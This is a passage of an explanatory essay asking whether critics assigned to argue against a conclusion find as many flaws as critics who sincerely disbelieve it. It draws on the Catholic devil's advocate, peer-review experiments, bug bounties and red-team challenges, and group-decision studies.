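# Assigned and Sincere Critics: Whether Critics Who Do Not Hold the Opposing View Find as Many Flaws as Those Who Do

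## What assigned and sincere critics are, and how their work is measured

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a conclusion, whether or not they disagree with it. The name comes from the Roman Catholic Church, which for centuries had an official whose job was to argue against declaring someone a saint. Intelligence agencies, companies and AI developers have since tried versions of the idea. The alternative, which the Church has also used, is to find someone who already thinks the conclusion is wrong and let them make the case.

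### The Church's devil's advocate

The official's proper title is promoter of the faith. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, traced the office to 1587 and to Pope Sixtus V, who founded the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled sainthood cases. But Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, found that Sixtus did not mention such a post when he set up the department. A general legal officer raised the objections case by case until Urban VIII required them in writing in 1630 and appointed the first permanent promoter, Antonio Cerri, in 1631. Fanning (1911), in *Promotor Fidei*, dated the office to 1708 instead, the year Clement XI split the promoter's job from the legal officer's, according to Molinari in *Devil's Advocate*.

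The procedure resembled a trial. A postulator argued for the candidate, the promoter argued against, and the cardinals and the pope decided. Fanning describes the promoter as a powerful opponent who saw every document, wrote the questions for witnesses outside Rome, proposed natural explanations for supposed miracles and looked for selfish motives behind apparently heroic acts. The case could not move forward until the candidate's supporters had satisfactorily answered the promoter's doubts.

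Accounts differ on whether the promoter had to raise even slight objections. Burtsell wrote that the duty covered "all possible arguments, even at times seemingly slight". In Gray's account of the early office, the official did not have to invent objections or bring up trivial ones, and in 1610 Giovanni Battista Spada, who held the role for the case of Charles Borromeo, reported having nothing to say against it. A critic who follows Burtsell's version will produce a long list with many weak objections, while one who follows Gray's will sometimes raise none.

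Molinari writes that the Church abandoned several promising cases because nobody could answer the promoter's objections, but gives no figures. An abandoned case is also ambiguous, because the promoter may have exposed an unworthy candidate or blocked a worthy one whose records were poor.

John Paul II (1983) changed the procedure in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, giving the preparation of each case to a relator, a member of the department's staff who studies the candidate's life and writes it up with an outside collaborator. The promoter stayed on to chair the meeting of theologians, vote in it and report on it, so writers overstate the change when they say, as they often do, that the pope abolished the devil's advocate. Monsignor Alberto Royo Mejía, the promoter interviewed in Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024), maintained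 that the idea behind the job is still the same. But the Church gave up most of the courtroom contest, and Gray notes that the law no longer explicitly requires the promoter to oppose anyone.

### A sincere critic testifies

Eighteen years after the reform, Church officials invited a sincere critic to give evidence. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, an atheist, had published a hostile book about Mother Teresa in 1995. In a *Vanity Fair* article, Hitchens (2001) described testifying against her that June before three clergymen in Washington. They worked through a long standard questionnaire from Rome, which opened with the holiness of her childhood, and agreed when he asked to skip ahead. He told them, among other things, that her Calcutta clinic offered hardly any medical treatment, that her order had never published an audit, and that she had taken money from Charles Keating, an American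 banker later convicted of fraud. He had brought evidence for these claims, but nobody asked to see it. They also didn't ask about miracles, which a separate commission was handling.

One of the three told Hitchens that Rome wanted the transcript by the end of the week. John Paul II beatified Mother Teresa (the step before sainthood) in 2003, and Pope Francis declared her a saint on 4 September 2016 (Gomes, 2018, *Fr. Cedric Prakash recalls Mother Teresa on her feast day*). Hitchens's article is one side's account of one morning and ends before the cardinals considered the case, so the weight they gave his testimony remains unknown. It does establish that the Church sought out a sincere critic and let him speak. It also shows that he could do much less in the room than a promoter under the old procedure, who would have written the questions himself.

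### Why counting saints does not settle it

One test of the old office is to compare the number of saints before and after 1983. Catholic World Report's *The New Saints and Blesseds of 2013* (2013) counted 168 new saints between 1903 and 1978, and 482 under John Paul II. *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints* (Barro and McCleary, 2017) left out martyrs and adjusted for factors such as the Catholic population and the length of each pope's reign. After these adjustments, John Paul II still beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes and canonized four times as many.

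But the critic's role was only one of the things that changed. Of those 482 saints, 402 were martyrs, whom the Church tends to name in large groups. McCleary and Barro (2022) point out in *Martyrs and Confessors* that the 1983 reforms also cut the wait before a case could open from 50 years to 5, and the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one. Royo adds that the relators cleared a backlog that had built up because the promoter had studied every case alone. Barro and McCleary attribute part of the growth to competition with Protestant churches. John Paul II became pope in 1978, so totals for his reign also include more than four years under the older rules.

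Even if the reform had changed nothing except the promoter's duties, the count of candidates who passed would still not show how many should have passed. If weakening the critic let through an extra hundred people, they might be unworthy candidates whom a promoter would have caught, or worthy ones whom a promoter would have held up with bad objections. We can't tell these apart because we have no independent way of knowing who deserved to be a saint.

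### Three kinds of critic and four questions

An *assigned critic* is a person or AI model told to argue against a conclusion, whatever they believe about it. The Church's promoter of the faith was one. Outside the Church, "devil's advocate" usually means one member of a group assigned to object to the group's preferred view, while a *red team* is a whole group assigned to attack a plan, a system or an assessment. A *sincere critic* disbelieved the conclusion before anyone asked for criticism. Psychologists call such a person an "authentic" or "genuine" dissenter. Charlan Nemeth's experiments compared these dissenters with devil's advocates. A *paid critic* earns a reward for each error they find, whatever they believe.

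The categories can overlap. An assigned critic may turn out to agree with the position they were assigned, and a sincere critic may also collect a bounty. Sincere critics aren't necessarily right, since many people reject a conclusion for poor reasons and don't know where a particular report goes wrong.

Either kind of critic could plausibly find more flaws. Sincere critics have often spent years on the subject before the hearing, as Hitchens had, and they have a reason to keep digging after an appointee would have stopped. But they may also be unable to give up a bad argument. Someone in Spada's position can drop an objection without losing face, and an organisation can appoint such a person even when nobody around disagrees, but an appointee can also do the job with a few token complaints. These are guesses about motive, and it would take evidence to show which effects are large.

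To find out, one has to ask four things about a critic:

1. How many of the real flaws does the critic find?
2. How many *false alarms* does the critic raise, meaning objections to something that is in fact correct?
3. Does the audience take the objections seriously? The person or AI model that hears the arguments and decides is the *judge*.
4. Does the critic's own belief shift towards the side they are arguing?

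Most studies of critics measure only one of these, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. A critic who finds every flaw may still persuade nobody, and an eloquent critic may convince the judge of flaws that don't exist. Research on AI debate, where two AI models argue opposite sides, often measures the accuracy of the judge's verdict, which depends on both what the critics found and how well they put it.

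### Recall and precision

The first two questions have standard measures. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that a critic finds. *Precision* is the share of the critic's objections that are real flaws. Suppose a report has 10 real flaws and two critics read it.

| | Objections | Real flaws found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4/10 = 40% | 4/8 = 50% |
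| Critic B | 30 | 6 | 24 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/30 = 20% |

Critic B finds more flaws than critic A but also raises more objections to check. Suppose that checking an objection takes an hour and always reveals the truth, and that catching a flaw saves *v* hours of trouble later. Critic A then saves a net 4*v* − 8 hours, and critic B saves 6*v* − 30. A is worth using when *v* is more than 2, and B when *v* is more than 5. B saves more time than A only when *v* is more than 11, because B's two extra flaws come with 22 extra objections to check. B is the obvious choice for a bridge design, but A is probably enough for an internal memo.

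The reader can also run out of time. Someone who can check only eight objections will confirm four flaws from A's list, but an average of only 1.6 from eight objections picked at random from B's list.

So far the author has checked every objection correctly. In practice, authors sometimes accept a mistaken objection and "correct" a passage that was right. Let *f* be the share of false alarms that the author accepts, and suppose that each one creates a new error and that the author fixes every real flaw the critic found. The report then has 6 + 4*f* errors after A's review and 4 + 24*f* after B's. The two totals are equal when *f* is one in ten. Above that, the report has more errors after B's review, even though B has the higher recall.

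Precision is easier to measure than recall because it requires checking only what the critic wrote down. Measuring recall requires knowing which flaws the critic missed. Researchers usually learn this by planting errors in a text or by waiting until events show who was right, but the Congregation of Rites could do neither.

### When a second critic helps

How much a second critic helps depends on whether the two have the same blind spots. Suppose each critic finds 40% of the flaws and misses 60%. If their misses are independent, meaning that each is just as likely to miss a flaw whether or not the other misses it, both miss a given flaw with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so together they find 64%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, they find only 40% together, and adding more critics with the same blind spots would not raise that figure.

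Between these cases, the joint recall is 0.64 − 0.24*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two critics' misses. At a correlation of one half, the pair finds 52% of the flaws. The correlation can also be negative, and critics who never find the same flaw together find 80%.

True independence is hard to get, even from two strangers, because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each critic finds 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Each critic's recall is still 40%. Together they find 96% of the easy flaws, which is 48% of all the flaws.

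This is a reason to want a sincere critic, and it is largely separate from effort or honesty. A colleague assigned to object has probably read the same sources as the report's writers and absorbed the same assumptions. An outsider who rejects the conclusion may have reached that view by a different route, and could be worth adding even with lower recall than the colleague. The same reasoning counts against hiring several sincere critics from one camp, since they may all object to the same paragraph.

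### Design choices

Four other features of the arrangement can matter as much as whether the critic believes the objections, and the promoter and Hitchens differed on nearly all of them.

- **Who picks the critic.** An organisation that chooses its own opponent can choose a gentle one, or an abrasive one whom everybody will discount. The pope appointed the promoter. Church officials invited Hitchens, although they could hardly have expected gentleness.
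- **What the critic may see.** Hidden evidence lowers recall, and it can lower precision too, because the critic will object to points that the hidden pages answer. The promoter had the whole file. Hitchens saw a questionnaire, which could not leave the room.
- **What the critic is rewarded for.** Payment per objection encourages padding. Payment per confirmed error discourages it, but also steers critics away from flaws that are hard to prove. A critic whose career depends on the people under criticism has a reason to go easy. The promoter's job was at least no bar to advancement: Prospero Lambertini held it for twenty years and later became Pope Benedict XIV. Hitchens joked about representing the Devil *pro bono*.
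- **Who must answer the objections.** The promoter could stop a case until its supporters replied. The clergymen in Washington listened to Hitchens in silence and sent off the tape.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show whether sincerity made either critic better or worse. A fair test would give both kinds of critic the same file, rewards and right to a reply, and vary only what they believed beforehand.

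## Journal referees: who notices the errors in a paper

Scientific journals come close to running that test. When a researcher submits a paper, the editor sends it to a few referees, specialists in the same field, who list its faults and recommend whether to publish it. They all get the same manuscript and instructions, but they hold different opinions about the subject. A referee who already disbelieves the paper's conclusion is a sincere critic, whether or not the editor knows it. Referees aren't assigned critics, because editors want a judgement rather than an attack.

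Researchers can also measure recall by sending referees a manuscript with known errors and counting how many they report. Few of these experiments have measured precision.

### The behaviourists and the impossible experiment

In the 1970s behaviourists gave children prizes for doing schoolwork. Their opponents claimed that this destroyed the children's own interest in the work once the prizes stopped, which behaviourists mostly denied. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) made up an experiment on this question and sent a short report of it to 75 referees who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist methods.

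In the invented experiment, one group of preschool children won toys for solving puzzles over four weeks, a second group could play with the same puzzles but won nothing, and a third had no puzzles. After a six-week break, the researchers measured how much the children played with the puzzles when nobody was offering prizes.

Every referee read the same introduction and methods, and Mahoney varied the rest at random. Some referees saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed the most interested, which a behaviourist would welcome. Others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that rewards seemed to have done harm. A third group got no results. The last two groups got ambiguous results, followed by a discussion arguing for one group that rewards had done no harm and for the other that they had.

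The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had not planned. According to the methods section, the researchers divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Referees who saw results had a second clue, because the table held data for 12 children. Mahoney received 67 reviews and checked which mentioned the problem.

| Version of the paper | Referees | Mentioned the mistake | Rating of the methods (0–6) | Recommendation (0 = reject, 6 = accept) |
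|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 12 | 3 (25%) | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Unwelcome results | 14 | 10 (71.4%) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 14 | 5 (35.7%) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 13 | 7 (53.8%) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 14 | 4 (28.6%) | 2.7 | 1.4 |

(The sizes of the first three groups follow from the percentages and the total of 67.)

The first two rows suggest that people who disbelieve a result are far better at finding what is wrong with it, but the groups are small. Mahoney reported the difference as significant at the 5% level, which it only just is, with a two-sided p-value of 0.047. If one more referee in the first group had mentioned the mistake, the p-value would have been 0.11.

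The mixed groups' results don't fit the idea that disagreeing with a paper helps people find its errors. If it did, the referees whose version ended by attacking rewards should have done better than those whose version ended by defending them. They did worse, with 4 out of 14 catching the mistake against 7 out of 13, though a gap of that size could easily be chance (p is about 0.25). General harshness doesn't explain the pattern either, since both mixed groups were keener to reject the paper than the group with unwelcome results but caught the mistake less often.

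The simple explanation could still hold if the referees reacted to the data and took little notice of the discussion, which made no significant difference to any of their ratings. The two mixed groups could then be treated as one, and their combined figure of 41% falls between the 25% and the 71%, about where we would expect readers with no strong reaction to be. But Mahoney did not predict this, and with so few referees it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

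Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs about rewards from their work for the journal rather than asking them. Some of them probably had doubts about the behaviourist position or didn't care much. But Mahoney assigned the versions at random, so a few misclassified referees would tend to shrink the difference between the groups and would be unlikely to create one.

A bigger problem is that Mahoney could count only what the referees wrote down. A referee who liked the paper may have noticed the eight children, taken the number for a typing error (which it was) and said nothing. One who disliked the paper had good reason to mention it. So the 71% could come from closer reading, a greater readiness to complain, or both.

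The ratings suggest that readiness to complain was at least part of the reason. All the referees read the same methods, but those given welcome results rated them 4.2 out of 6, while those given unwelcome results rated them 2.4. One referee in the first group called the paper "a very fine study", while one in the second said it had "so many problems" that it was hard to know where to begin.

### A preference for positive results

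Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment of this type, described in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*. They invented a clinical trial about preventing infections after surgery. All the patients had antibiotics before the operation, and half had them for another 24 hours afterwards. In one version of the paper, one of the treatments worked better, and in the other there was no clear difference between them. Both versions contained the same five deliberate errors in the same places, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

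Two orthopaedic journals sent the paper to 238 reviewers, and 210 returned a review. Reviewers of the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 errors, while reviewers of the positive version found 0.41. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers of the positive version scored them higher (8.24 against 7.53). They were also more likely to recommend publication (97.3% against 80%).

This looks like Mahoney's result with better numbers, but it is about something else. Surgeons were still debating whether the extra antibiotics were worthwhile, and Emerson's team picked the question because either answer would matter to patients. A surgeon who routinely gave the extra day of treatment might dislike a finding of no difference, and one who didn't might be pleased by it. Random assignment should have spread both types evenly over the two versions. What remains is a general preference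 for papers that find an effect. (The team did not measure the surgeons' opinions, so if nearly all of them believed in the extra day, belief could still have played a part.)

A preference for positive findings can't explain Mahoney's result. The welcome and unwelcome versions had the same curves with the labels swapped, so their effects were equally clear.

The strength of the preference for positive results elsewhere is less certain. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* described a later experiment that found the preference to be real but not huge. The organisers of a 2015 conference gave each of 127 reviewers a dummy abstract with either a significant or a non-significant result.

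Science News also reported an older study unrelated to belief. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, had helped send Scandinavian reviewers the same paper in either English or their own language. They judged the English version to be better and missed more of the errors Riis had planted in it.

These experiments suggest that referees report more errors when they have any reason to think less of a paper. Disbelieving its conclusion is one such reason, and a dull result and the language the paper is written in seem to be others. An organisation that can't find a sincere critic might therefore get some of the same benefit by changing what the reader expects, for instance by removing a famous author's name or withholding the results.

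### How much a referee normally misses

Both groups in the Emerson experiment did badly. One found an average of 0.85 of the five errors (17%) and the other found 0.41 (8%), even though the reviewers had agreed beforehand that they might receive a test paper during the year.

Those errors were meant to be subtle. For a more general baseline, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

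Journals use several referees partly because each one misses most of the errors. If each referee finds 29% of them, and their misses are independent, two would together find about half and three would find 64%. The true figures are probably lower. The *BMJ* reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had divided patients between treatments, so a second referee would often have found the same flaw.

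Mahoney's referees disagreed a great deal. They expected their ratings of the methods to agree closely, with a coefficient of 0.69, but the actual figure was 0.03. This doesn't mean that they would miss different errors, because two referees can overlook the same mistake and still give a paper very different marks.

Schroter's team also tried training some reviewers, either in a face-to-face course or with a self-study package, while a control group received neither. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 Cochrane review, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a gain of about six percentage points in recall. Cochrane rated the evidence as low-certainty. ASAPbio, an organisation that works on reforming peer review, notes that this small improvement was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers had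 also become more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may have made them stricter as well as more skilful.

In Emerson's experiment, changing the result from positive to null raised recall by about nine points, slightly more than training did. The papers and the errors were different, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it seems that a referee's attitude to a paper can affect recall about as much as a short training course does.

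A referee's attitude to a paper is hard to study without an experiment, because reading the paper also shapes that attitude. Over 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who rejected a paper had identified the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Those who rejected it may have done so because they had found a serious flaw, or they may have disliked it from the first page and then looked for flaws. Mahoney and Emerson's team avoided this problem by randomly assigning the results each referee saw.

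### Better detection or more objections?

When disbelievers report more errors in a paper, they may be better at telling flawed passages from sound ones, or they may just object more readily. Objecting more readily would also catch more errors, since someone who objects to every sentence will find them all, but it would produce more false alarms.

Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, makes the difference precise. Suppose each passage in a paper gives the reader some impression of wrongness, and the reader objects when the strength of that impression passes a threshold. Across sound passages, the strength follows a bell curve. Flawed passages have the same curve shifted upwards, and the size of the shift measures how well the reader can tell the two apart.

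Suppose a paper has 10 flawed passages and 90 sound ones, and the flawed ones seem worse to a reader by one standard deviation on average. A reader whose threshold for objecting is one standard deviation above the average sound passage will object to 50% of the flawed passages and 16% of the sound ones, or about 5 real flaws and 14 false alarms. If the reader lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, those rates rise to 69% and 31%, or about 7 real flaws and 28 false alarms. Recall has risen from 50% to 69% and precision has fallen from 26% to 20%, although the reader is no better at recognising a flaw.

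To find out which of these happens when people disbelieve a conclusion, researchers have to show them both sound and unsound arguments. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) did this with political arguments in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. In their first study, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 short arguments, half with liberal conclusions and half with conservative ones. In half of each set, the conclusion followed from the premises. One argument was that all dangerous drugs should be illegal, marijuana is a dangerous drug, and therefore marijuana should be illegal. The researchers told participants to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

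The participants judged 73% of the arguments correctly. Liberals were better than conservatives at catching unsound arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives were better at catching unsound arguments for liberal ones. This favors sincere critics, but both sides also rejected more of the sound arguments for conclusions they disliked. On average, they lost about as much accuracy on the sound arguments as they gained on the unsound ones.

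Gampa's team directly tested whether disbelief makes people better at telling good arguments from bad. If it did, it should have lowered their opinion of the bad arguments more than of the good ones. The odds ratio for that difference was 0.99, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. So the participants' politics shifted their threshold for accepting an argument but left their ability to tell good arguments from bad about the same.

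Two further studies found the same pattern. In one, 1,489 people practised on easy examples with immediate feedback before judging political arguments in everyday language. The other used a nationally representative sample. In both, people's politics affected which arguments they accepted, and the effect did not differ significantly between sound and unsound arguments. PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* describes a later study by Aspernäs and colleagues, which also found flawed reasoning on both the left and the right.

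*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence on the other side. Participants solved logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated other people's arguments on the same problems, but the experimenters had included one of the participant's own arguments, presented as someone else's and as supporting an answer the participant had not given. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were not simply objecting to everything.

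The two findings are compatible if disagreement mainly affects how hard people look. Gampa's participants had to judge every argument, and each was only a few lines long, so even a lazy reader had little to skip. Trouche's participants had been careless when they wrote their own arguments, and read them properly only when they seemed to come from someone who disagreed. Refereeing is more like the second case. A paper is long, nobody checks how closely the referee has read it, and noticing that eight children can't be split evenly into groups of three takes attention more than judgement.

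The model also gives a rough check on Mahoney's numbers. If the whole difference between 25% and 71% came from a lower threshold, and the referees who liked the results had objected to 5% of the sound passages, those who disliked them would have objected to 34%. That seems too high, so some of the difference probably came from closer reading. Mahoney did not count objections to sound passages, so this remains a guess.

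Editors should therefore use a hostile referee's report as a list of places to look for errors. A hostile referee is likely to find some that a friendly one would miss, but the report needs more checking before anyone acts on it.

### Paying people to find errors

Organisations can also pay critics to look hard for flaws, whatever the critics believe. Software companies, for example, offer bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) shows that Google received more high-value reports after it raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious category. Higher rewards apparently do lead critics to find more flaws, at least where the company can check each report by trying the attack.

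The psychologist Ruben Arslan brought the idea to research by offering to pay anyone who found errors in his own published work. Arslan wrote in *Bug Bounty Program* that an anonymous form for reporting mistakes had brought in only one submission, although it was a good one and led to a published correction. He raised another drawback of open offers in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020). The author hears only from people who find something, so if nobody writes in, the work may be sound or nobody may have looked.

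Arslan and three other psychologists dealt with this in their 2020 Red Team Challenge by hiring a fixed number of critics. Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript they were about to submit to a journal. Twenty-two people offered to criticise it, and the organisers drew five at random to cover different kinds of expertise, such as statistics and code checking. Each received $200 and had three weeks with the manuscript, the data and the code. The organisers also promised $100 to charity for every new "critical problem" the critics found, up to $2,000 in total.

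Arslan decided which problems were critical. He got the job partly because he had been sceptical of the research plans when he heard about them at a conference. So the organisers made a sincere critic the judge, while the people looking for errors were strangers whom nobody had asked for their opinion of the hypothesis. Choosing a sceptical judge is sensible if the worry is that authors will dismiss objections too easily. But such a judge could also accept too many objections, for the reasons Gampa's results suggest.

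*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) reports that the five critics sent in 107 error reports, among which Arslan counted 18 separate critical issues. He set the payment at $100 for a problem that might invalidate the paper's inferences, $20 for a minor problem with reproducing the analysis and $10 for anything else that was easy to fix. The total came to $660.

Five of the errors were major:

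- two limitations of a key experimental manipulation that the authors had not known about
- a faulty power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs
- a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplementary material
- missing information about the sample

Coles and his co-authors put off submitting the paper and began a new study to deal with some of the problems.

Including stipends, the exercise cost $1,660, or $332 for each major error, which is cheap compared with running a flawed study and then having to run another. That figure excludes the time the authors spent on 107 reports, only about one in six of which produced a separate critical issue. Precision was higher than one in six, because some of the other reports will have been duplicates or small but genuine points. Recall is unknown because nobody had planted any errors, and a sixth critic might have found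 another five.

It is also unclear how much the money mattered. In interviews afterwards, the critics said that the donations had not motivated them much, but that they liked finding errors and thought the pay was decent. They could also see the data and code, and the organisers had asked them to look for errors in every part of the project. Any of these might explain why they found so many errors. Lakens and Tiokhin concluded only that such a review is feasible.

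### A bounty on published papers

Arslan is also involved in ERROR, a larger scheme that checks influential papers after publication. Malte Elson runs it at the University of Bern, with 250,000 Swiss francs of funding for the four years from February 2024, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for each paper they examine, whatever they find. They also earn a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for errors, depending on how serious the errors are (Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives the full terms).

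Unusually, ERROR pays the authors too. They receive money for taking part and a bonus if their work holds up, even if it has minor errors. The payments are meant to stop authors from treating the reviewer as an enemy. Elson's team needs their help because in most cases only they can supply the data and code.

ERROR therefore examines a paper only if its authors agree, and most don't. Elson's team had sent almost 60 invitations by May 2024 and received 13 acceptances, according to a column by Elson quoted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*. People who suspect that their analysis is a mess are presumably less likely to say yes, in which case ERROR's papers will have a lower error rate than the literature as a whole. A sincere critic who has spent years attacking a paper doesn't need the authors' permission, but may have little to examine without the data.

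The first completed review was of a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, found only minor errors, and The Transmitter interviewed both of them in *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* that ERROR had published four reviews by July 2025, and that one of the four papers had a major error that affected a core conclusion. ERROR planned about 100 reviews in four years, but at the rate of its first 17 months it would publish about 11. A 2026 talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, *ERЯOR*, gives the same aims and payment rules but no results.

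One serious error in four papers is striking, but four papers are far too few to estimate how common such errors are. As with the Red Team Challenge, nobody knows what the reviewers missed. When a paid reviewer finds nothing important, the paper may be fine or the reviewer may have overlooked an error. Planting a few errors in some of the papers would help distinguish the two cases, if authors would accept it.

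### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave the same paper to both assigned and sincere critics and counted the flaws each group found. Mahoney compared people who disliked a result with people who liked it, and told neither group to attack the paper. The Red Team Challenge and ERROR tell reviewers to look for errors, but they have no comparison group and don't record what the reviewers believed beforehand.

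The experiment would not be hard to design. Nobody can randomly assign people to disbelieve something, and those who already disbelieve it may also know more about the subject, but Mahoney's swapped labels avoid both problems. An experimenter could recruit referees who all hold one view, then show half of them results that support it and half results that contradict it. In each half, the experimenter would tell some referees to make the strongest case against the paper and ask the rest to review it as usual. The assigned critics would be the referees who saw welcome results and were told to argue against the paper, and the sincere critics would be those who saw unwelcome results and reviewed it as usual. The manuscript would need planted errors to measure recall, and someone would have to check every other objection to count the false alarms.

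*Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of major errors the *BMJ* reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. With that much variation, the experiment would need around 190 referees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one training made, about half an error out of nine. With groups the size of Mahoney's, it could reliably detect only a difference of two errors or more.

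## Discussion groups facing a devil's advocate or a real dissenter

Unlike a referee, who works alone and leaves an editor to decide what to do with the report, a critic in a meeting faces the people whose plan is under attack, and objections achieve little unless those people take them seriously. Since the 1970s, management researchers have tested whether groups decide better when someone is assigned to object. Psychologists later compared these assigned critics with people who really disagreed, but they mostly measured how the listeners reacted. None of the experiments below counted how many real flaws a critic found or how many false alarms they raised.

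### An assigned critic or none

The management experiments test two ways of building opposition into a discussion. In *devil's advocacy*, one subgroup proposes a plan and another criticises it, without having to offer an alternative. In *dialectical inquiry*, the second subgroup writes a rival plan based on the opposite assumptions and debates the first subgroup. Suppose a company wants to build a factory abroad because it expects wages there to stay low. A devil's advocate would argue that wages may rise. Someone using dialectical inquiry would assume that they will rise and might propose automating the factory at home. Researchers often compare both methods with *consensus*, in which the members talk until they reach a plan they can all accept.

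Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the three approaches using middle managers whose companies were promoting them quickly. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members also reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but were less willing to accept the group's decision.

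An earlier experiment with MBA students, by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), had similar results. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how management academics judged each group's recommendations for a business case and the assumptions behind them. The judges rated the consensus groups' work lowest, but the members of those groups were the most satisfied and the most eager to keep working together.

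Some of this reluctance may be healthy, since people who have just heard serious objections to a plan ought to be less sure of it. It is still a problem for an organisation that needs the same people to carry the plan out. The problem may lessen with practice. Schweiger's managers used their method more than once, and with experience they made better decisions, took less time and reacted more favourably.

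To find where the improvement came from, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's plan with what its members could do alone. Groups using either form of organised conflict made better recommendations than their average member, and even than their best member. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than their average or best member.

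The finding about group feeling has not been replicated in every study. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers, but replaced the written case with a computerised business game. Their participants were more satisfied with the two conflict methods than with consensus, and found the debates exhilarating. This is weak evidence, because each method was used by only four student groups and two manager groups, but it suggests that the bad feeling may depend on the task. Chanin and Simko also found that dialectical inquiry led groups to spend more on factories and research, which they took as a sign of long-term thinking, although higher spending does not show that the groups made better decisions.

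Researchers argued for years about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better, and the results are mixed. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions in the 1986 experiment. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also favored devil's advocacy, which led groups to consider more alternatives and choose a better one. Schweiger's managers did equally well with either method.

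Schwenk (1989) pooled the studies in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* and, by Simko's account, concluded that neither technique was superior. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite Schwenk's later review (1990) for the broader conclusion that these techniques improve group decisions. They caution, however, that the improvement may come from the structure the techniques give the discussion and not from the dissent.

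Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies spanning fifty years. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case studies inside companies support dialectical inquiry. This may be because the companies already had sincere critics. In the first of those case studies, from 1969, Richard Mason worked with a firm whose top executives had split into two camps with nearly opposite views of the business. Mason presented both sides' cases and showed that every figure in the company's accounts could support either one. The executives then wrote a new plan.

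Some people in that firm really believed in the rival plan, whereas a laboratory group normally has to argue for one that nobody supports. Dialectical inquiry may work well when people already disagree, but devil's advocacy may be better for introducing disagreement when they don't. This is only a guess, because the case studies had no comparison groups.

An assigned critique can help even when there is no live critic for people to like, resent or win over. In a 1978 experiment that Simko describes, Robert Cosier and colleagues had 108 business students run a simulated shop for eight rounds. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some the plan with a critique, some the plan with a counterplan, and some no advice. The students were compared on profit, which is a firmer measure than a judge's rating. Those given the critique made more than those given the plan alone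 or the counterplan in all three simulated markets, and more than those given no advice in two of the three.

### Nemeth's scripted dissenters

The management experiments show that an assigned critic can be better than none. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know whether an assigned critic is as good as a real dissenter. She had long argued that people underrate dissent because they value it only for the chance that the dissenter is right. In her view, hearing someone disagree makes the majority search more widely and consider more alternatives, even when the dissenter is wrong. If so, an assigned critic can fully replace a real dissenter only by having the same effect on listeners.

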